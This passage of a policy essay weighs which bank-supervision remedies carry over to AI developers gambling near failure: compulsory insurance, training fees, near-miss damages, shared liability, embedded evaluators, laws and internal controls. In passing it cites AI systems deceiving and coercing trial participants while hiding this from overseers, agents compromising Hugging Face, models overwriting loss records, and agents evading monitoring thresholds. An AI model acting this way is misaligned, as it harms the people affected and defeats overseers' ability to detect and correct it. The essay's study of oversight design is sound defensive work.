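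## Which remedies carry over to actors gambling with AI

A bank supervisor can stop a gamble if an examiner can see that the bank's equity is nearly gone and the law lets the supervisor close the bank. A remedy for gambling with AI likewise needs somebody who can measure the condition that triggers the remedy and somebody with power over the actor. An employer can usually measure that condition in its own managers and has power over them. Regulators and insurers could have some of both abilities with companies, but almost nobody has either with a government.

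### Companies that cannot pay for the harm they cause

In 1986 the economist Steven Shavell analysed the judgment-proof problem, in which a company that could not pay for all the harm it might do has too little reason to prevent it.

The software company with six weeks of cash has 5 million left, and its agent could do 500 million of damage. Suppose the chance of that damage is 2 per cent, and a safeguard costing 0.5 million would halve it. The safeguard would save the victims 5 million on average. The company can never pay more than its 5 million, so the safeguard would save it only 50,000 on average, and it does not buy it. A company with assets of 1,000 million would.

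Being close to failure makes the problem worse. Trout describes a model by Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which a company can fail because of an accident or because it earns too little. If an accident is the main danger, the owners also have their future profits to protect, and they may take even more care than the law intends. If the company is about to run out of money anyway, spending on safety brings failure closer, so it takes less care than its small assets alone would predict. Studies have found less safe products or more workplace injuries at companies in financial distress, although tight budgets could explain this without any gamble for survival.

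Whether the leading AI developers are judgment-proof depends on the size of the disaster. Trout estimated in 2025 that one company could buy at most about $20 billion of commercial insurance, and considered which developers could pay that much themselves. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could, but several start-ups, then including Anthropic, probably could not. Anthropic has since become much richer, but no developer could pay for the worst disasters. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion.

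Regulators could require developers to hold more assets, as they require banks to hold more equity. This would help with moderate harms. But a bank cannot lose more than its assets, whereas a developer could cause more harm than its assets would cover. A developer holding $20 billion would lose no more in a disaster costing $1 trillion than in one costing $20 billion. Trout also points out that forbidding companies to operate below a minimum level of assets would put more of them close to closure. Making shareholders pay as well would raise more money, but no group of shareholders could cover $1 trillion.

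Trout doubts that inability to pay is the main problem at the largest developers. Trout thinks the heads of OpenAI and xAI wouldn't behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash, because these executives believe the race for market share will decide the future of their companies and perhaps of humanity.

### Compulsory insurance

If developers had to buy insurance, they would pay for risk in advance. An insurer would charge at least 10 million, the average loss, to cover the 500 million of damage the software company might cause. The company has only 5 million, so it could not afford the premium and could not lawfully release the agent. A healthy company could spend 0.5 million on the safeguard and cut its premium by 5 million.

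Insurance could stop a desperate developer from gambling, even though a higher premium does not stop an insolvent bank. The bank already holds its depositors' money when the insurer charges the premium, and the deposit guarantee continues whatever the bank does. If developers had to buy cover before releasing anything, an insurer could block a release by refusing cover, but an authority would have to enforce the requirement.

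An insured company has less reason to be careful, so compulsory insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh this moral hazard. Insurers have sometimes achieved this. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants and adjusts each plant's premium according to the results. Car insurers jointly fund crash research. Trout also cites Judson Boomhower's 2019 study of oil and gas drilling as evidence that an insurance requirement can improve safety.

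In other markets, insurers have underpriced risk to win customers, or helped policyholders avoid liability by ticking boxes and hiding information. When a risk is new, insurers often sell small policies and use the resulting claims to set prices, but this method doesn't work for a rare catastrophe.

Trout therefore proposes requiring only the few developers of the most advanced models to buy cover, for named catastrophes, with a limit of perhaps $2 billion or more. They could not use their own insurance subsidiaries, which would have no independent reason to restrain them. Insurers told Trout they might sell a few hundred million dollars of cover for an annual premium of 6 to 10 per cent of the limit. At that rate, $2 billion of cover would cost $120–200 million a year, but Trout expects the ordinary market to stop supplying cover much above $500 million. The government would then have to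 either press developers to form a mutual, an insurer they own together, or make insurance companies share the risk.

The main objection is that insurers do not know how to price the risk. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff argue from the record of cyberattack insurance that insurers would struggle to tell a safe AI developer from a dangerous one. Trout replies that even a crude price based on the scale of a company's operations would discourage reckless growth, and that insurers can make cover conditional on particular safeguards. Trout works for a company that insures AI, but the company did not fund the research.

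For a desperate company, an insurance policy's conditions matter more than its price. Once the company has paid the premium, it loses little from further damage, so the insurer must be able to stop a release that breaks those conditions.

### A government fee for each training run

Commercial insurers cannot cover a disaster that would bankrupt them too. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes that the government provide the cover and charge developers a fee each time they train a model using more than a set amount of computing. If a training run carried a 0.1 per cent chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion, the fee would be $1 billion. Human extinction would leave no one to compensate, so for that risk the fee would work only as a tax on dangerous training runs.

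The government would estimate how bad each kind of disaster would be and survey experts, including the developers, on how likely it was. To encourage honest answers, the survey would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method that pays more for answers that are more common than respondents predicted. For example, if respondents expect 15 per cent of the others to say that a disaster is likely, but 30 per cent do, those who said so earn a bonus. The method is meant to reward people for reporting private information that others underestimate. Since developers would gain from understating the danger, the government could ignore a developer's own answers when setting that developer's fee.

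Trout wants a price based on risk, for a reason that also applies to deposit insurance. When the American government insured nuclear plants, it charged each plant a fixed rate multiplied by its maximum power output. An operator paid the same however carefully it ran the plant, much as reckless and careful thrifts once paid the same premium.

The objection is that a survey can collect only what experts know, and they have never observed such a catastrophe, so even honest experts may all be wrong. Trout also acknowledges that the method needs more testing and some protection against collusion.

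A training fee also comes too early, before a company becomes desperate. The software company has already built its agent, so a training fee does nothing to discourage the release. A second fee at release would fix this, but only if someone could stop a company that had not paid from releasing its agent.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Courts cannot collect damages after a catastrophe that bankrupts the developer or destroys the legal system. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) proposes that courts make developers pay for the risk of such a catastrophe earlier, when a smaller accident reveals it.

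In Weil's example, an AI system running a clinical trial deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its overseers. The drug harms 100 people, and each can claim $100,000, or $10 million in all. The court also finds that using such a system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each victim receives another $20 million in punitive damages.

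This sum would make developers bear the full cost of the risk only if every dangerous deployment led to a near miss and a successful lawsuit. If only one in ten did, developers would expect to pay $200 million, so courts would have to raise the award tenfold.

The legal obstacles are large. American courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and are reluctant to make them many times larger than ordinary damages. In Weil's example they are 200 times the ordinary damages. Weil thinks state courts or legislatures could change these rules. Trout objects that the law would have to change well beyond AI, and that juries' estimates would vary so much that companies might prefer to spend money on good lawyers rather than safety. Weil replies that every safety policy rests on some estimate of the danger, and that a jury at least knows how one system failed.

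Weil accepts that the plan would not work if catastrophes came without smaller accidents first. The plan also has little effect on a company near failure. The software company cannot pay 500 million, so the prospect of owing 2 billion does not deter it any further. Near-miss damages could restrain a rich developer, but a poor one would also need compulsory insurance, which Weil supports.

### Making competitors share the bill

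When an insurer fails, guaranty associations in American states make other insurers help pay its claims. Friedman proposes the same for AI. If a developer caused more harm than it could pay for, the other leading developers would cover the rest, with riskier companies paying more. A formula could estimate each company's riskiness from figures such as its computing use and AI revenue.

Suppose a failing developer causes $100 billion of harm and can pay $20 billion. A competitor liable for 30 per cent of the rest would owe $24 billion. If the competitor puts the chance of the disaster at 2 per cent, its expected cost is $480 million, and it should be willing to pay almost that much to prevent the disaster. It might lend the failing developer money to finish its safety tests, or buy the company.

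The usual objection is moral hazard, because a company may be less careful if its competitors will pay. Friedman's main answer is to make the company at fault spend all its own money first. That works for a company with money to lose, but a failing company has none, so only its competitors have a new reason for caution. They can act on it only if they can see what happens inside the failing company and influence it. The failing company might also demand that they pay it not to release its system.

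Ohio's experience is discouraging because the thrifts that shared a guarantee fund with Home State had the same motive to watch it, but the fund still collapsed.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In October 2026 Anthropic gave employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. The six evaluators received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic could not veto their published conclusions.

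Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised this in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he compared the arrangement to banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees.

OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR and three other organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Their access is narrower. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models try to subvert their own training or controls. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's alignment tests.

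| | Bank examiner | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis of access | Law | Company's consent | Company's consent |
| Scope | Whole bank | Employee-like access | Agreed topics, for weeks or months |
| Publication | Ratings are confidential | Publishes, but Anthropic can require redactions | Publish, but OpenAI can redact and ask for delays |
| Can force the company to correct its records | Yes | No | No |
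| Can help to close or halt the company | Yes | No | No |

Being inside a company does help evaluators measure risk. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders used to test mainly the finished model, shortly before its release. Testing then could not have caught the incident in which OpenAI's agents compromised Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. How a company monitors its models can also matter as much as the models themselves, and outsiders cannot easily see that monitoring.

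Even with good access, evaluators may not reach a clear answer. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research, but much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that the details could help other developers advance faster. METR was at least able to tell readers about the redactions. Secrecy does less harm in bank supervision, because examiners can act on what the public cannot see.

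In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers no, because Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it. Gyges also doubts METR's independence. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate, which would remove only the most direct conflict of interest.

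Gyges is right about power but underestimates publicity. Customers, investors and legislators could all respond to a damning report while the company still has a reputation to protect. But a company near failure could end the arrangement or ignore the findings. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations may achieve little if companies give the findings little weight in their decisions.

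OpenAI's promise changed even without a crisis. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to give evaluators "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praised the choice of evaluators but concluded that the pilot did not meet Altman's commitment.

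### Laws that companies cannot cancel

Laws can make evaluation compulsory. With SB 315, Illinois became the first American state to require annual independent audits of large developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

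These laws resemble the reporting side of bank supervision. An audit could show that a company has skipped its own tests, and incident reports could give insurers and courts some of the data they lack. But a company with six weeks of cash could make its whole gamble between two annual audits, and an incident report comes after the harm, when the company may already have closed.

Whistleblower protection could work faster, because an employee may know about a reckless plan before any auditor does. It would matter most in the case of the manager hiding failed safety tests. But the warning must reach somebody willing to act on it, and the examiners' warnings in Ohio did not.

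Size thresholds may also exempt the companies most likely to gamble. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A small developer near failure has more reason to gamble than the biggest developers do, although the biggest can do the most damage.

The proposal closest to a supervisor's power to close a bank comes from an AI developer. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines American legislation that would require risk assessments, outside audits and embedded evaluators. The legislation would also let the government block risky training runs and would impose a waiting period before a much stronger model could help build its successor. According to Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, the plan was poorly received outside Anthropic.

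The same essay disclosed that Anthropic had delayed some training (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). A prosperous company can afford to do this voluntarily. A legal power to block matters more for a company that cannot afford to wait. That power would have to cover releases as well as training, because the software company has already trained its agent.

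### What could replace the capital ratio

A regulator with blocking power would still need to know when to use it. For an AI developer, the equivalent of a bank's capital ratio would compare what the company and its insurers could pay with the harm its systems might do.

In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) suggest a way to estimate that harm. One team writes detailed stories of possible catastrophes, a separate team of insurance underwriters estimates the probability and cost of each, and the two teams then repeat the process. The method is meant to stop analysts from assuming that the worst disaster so far is the worst that could happen. American terrorism insurers already do something similar. In one official exercise, they estimated their losses from an imagined car bomb that scatters radioactive caesium over Atlanta.

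Suppose the underwriters consider two catastrophes. One has a 1 per cent chance each year of costing $50 billion, and the other has a 0.1 per cent chance of costing $1 trillion. The average annual loss is $0.5 billion plus $1 billion, or $1.5 billion. If another team puts the chance of the larger catastrophe at 1 per cent, the total rises to $10.5 billion. If a company could challenge a trigger that varied this much, it could also manipulate it by finding underwriters who give lower estimates. The method could help a government decide which dangers to prepare for, but it is too imprecise to be the only basis for deciding when to halt a company.

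The amount of computing used to build a model is much easier to measure, but like the size of a bank's balance sheet, it indicates how much harm is possible, not whether the company is in trouble. It also becomes a less reliable guide as developers learn to build dangerous capabilities into smaller models.

A workable trigger would probably combine facts that outsiders can check: how many months of cash a developer has left, whether it has completed the required tests, whether it has given evaluators access, and whether it has fixed problems they reported earlier. A cash threshold of six months would give the software company time to finish its three months of tests, but a threshold of six weeks would be too late. A developer that failed these checks would need outside approval before giving a new system more users or more powers, and the regulator would not have to prove that the system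 was dangerous.

This rule might lead investors to desert a company as its cash approached the limit, and it would restrict some companies that would have been cautious anyway, as most distressed American banks were. It would also not cover a rich company that takes reckless risks because it fears losing the race.

### Limits on release and a way to close

Limits on growth may work better for AI than for banks, which can still gamble with the assets they already have. The software company's stake consists mostly of its customers' systems, so limiting the agent to ten customers, or to reading files without changing them, reduces the stake. Customers can impose such limits by refusing to give the agent passwords, and companies that rent out computing power can cut the agent off. These limits fail if the agent can spread beyond the systems it was given, or if the company publishes the model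 for anyone to download.

Like the largest banks, an AI developer could prepare a resolution plan that states who would take custody of its models, who could switch off its running agents and where the money for this would come from. The plan would have to be ready before the developer ran out of cash. Another company might then buy the developer or hire its staff. The prospect of an orderly sale would also give managers an alternative to gambling.

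Deferred pay can help at the same stage, as long as the amount forfeited rises with the loss. An AI company could apply this rule to accidents it can measure, but a manager who has already forfeited a whole bonus has none of it left to lose in a catastrophe.

### Checks on managers and their agents

The lessons of Barings and Macquarie carry over more directly, because an employer has clear authority over a manager. The people who gain from deploying a system should not judge whether it is safe. A manager who is hiding failed tests should not choose the testers, set their pay or decide which results the auditor receives. The manager's AI agent should not do these things either, because it may have been told to get the product approved.

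The auditor should take test results directly from the machines that produced them, just as Barings should have phoned the American broker itself. Agents should not be able to change the records used to judge them. In the simulation where AI models overwrote data on a company's losses, a copy that the models could not edit would have exposed the change.

The company could also adapt compulsory leave by having another team run the project for two weeks without the manager or the agent. Any deception that needed daily attention would then fail. It should question an agent's requests for money, computing power or passwords that its task does not require, as Barings' managers in London should have questioned Leeson's requests for cash.

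The company should also hide its monitoring rules from the agent, which might otherwise stay just below the thresholds for investigation, as Klein did.

Employers can also make honesty less risky. The manager might have had nothing to hide if reporting the first failed test hadn't meant losing the job. This requires targets that leave room for delay, because even a well-designed check puts pressure on people who must produce a result they can't achieve.

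All these controls assume that the employer wants the truth. If the chief executive is the one gambling, safety staff need to report to someone else, such as independent directors or a regulator.

### Governments

A government can cancel its own insurance rules, exempt itself from lawsuits and keep evaluators out. Weil acknowledges that liability starts to break down if a state takes over AI development, and that courts in one country may be unable to collect from developers in another. Outsiders can often see that a government is losing a war, but they may know little about its AI systems. The remaining remedies are to limit a government's means to gamble, make defeat more bearable or bind it in advance.

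Suppliers can limit an actor's means to gamble with AI. A country that makes advanced chips can refuse to export them, and a company that rents out computing power can stop serving a foreign army. Amodei wants the United States to keep its export controls on China while the two countries cooperate on safety. But a supplier cannot take back chips it has already delivered, and a leader who expects to be cut off may use an unsafe system sooner. It is therefore safer to limit supply before a crisis than to threaten to do so during one.

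Rivals can offer a leader facing defeat a tolerable exit. In the earlier example, using the system raises the chance of survival from 5 to 30 per cent and lowers the chance of defeat from 95 to 50 per cent, but adds a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe. Suppose survival is worth 1 to the leader, defeat 0 and catastrophe only −0.5, because the leader expects to die after either defeat or catastrophe. Using the system is then worth 0.20, compared with 0.05 for refusing.

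If the rival offers safe exile, defeat becomes worth some larger amount, D. When the offer stands whatever the leader does, the leader refuses the system if

0.05 + 0.95D > 0.20 + 0.50D,

or whenever D is above one-third. If the offer ends once the leader uses the system, the 0.50D disappears from the right-hand side and D need only exceed about 0.16. A conditional offer can therefore be much less generous and still work.

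The leader has to believe the offer, though, and may fear arrest or murder after giving up power. A reputation for offering generous exits could also encourage future leaders to start wars, and victims will object to letting the leader escape punishment. These are serious drawbacks, but punishment that is equally severe before and after a catastrophe gives the leader no reason to stop before it happens.

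The best time to limit what a government can do with AI is before it is desperate. It could require the legislature's separate approval to connect an AI system to its weapons, or build the weapons so that connecting one would take months. Such legal or physical barriers give other people time to object while a leader removes them, whereas a promise that the leader can cancel overnight gives little protection. Governments can also agree on limits together, as long as each can check the other's compliance. The United States and China have set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which may prevent misunderstandings but does not stop either of them from using an unsafe system.

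### Verdict on each remedy

The verdicts below concern companies and their employees unless the table says otherwise.

| Remedy | Can anyone measure the trigger? | Does anyone have power over the actor? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separating safety checks from those who gain | Yes, from direct records | Yes, the employer | Carries over |
| Compulsory leave and limits on an agent's access | Yes | Yes, the employer | Carries over |
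| Limits on release | Yes, by users and powers granted | Yes, until others have copies | Carries over in part |
| Minimum assets | Assets yes, possible harm poorly | Yes, with a new law | Carries over in part |
| Compulsory insurance | Roughly | Yes, if cover is a condition of release | Carries over in part |
| Risk-priced government fee | Roughly, from expert opinion | Yes for training, and for release if the law covers it | Carries over in part |
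| Damages for near misses | Only after an accident | Yes over rich companies, little over poor ones | Carries over in part |
| Shared liability | Roughly | Only if competitors gain access and influence | Carries over in part |
| Deferred pay | Yes for ordinary accidents | Yes, until the manager has nothing left to forfeit | Carries over in part |
| Embedded evaluators | Better than outsiders can | No, unless a law adds it | Carries over in part |
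| Early intervention | Cash and missed tests yes, danger poorly | Not without power to block releases | Carries over in part |
| Planned sale or closure | Yes, from remaining cash | Yes over the company, not over copied models | Carries over in part |
| Unlimited liability for a catastrophe | Only afterwards | No, because the owners cannot pay | Does not carry over |
| Closing or fining a government | Poorly | No | Does not carry over |
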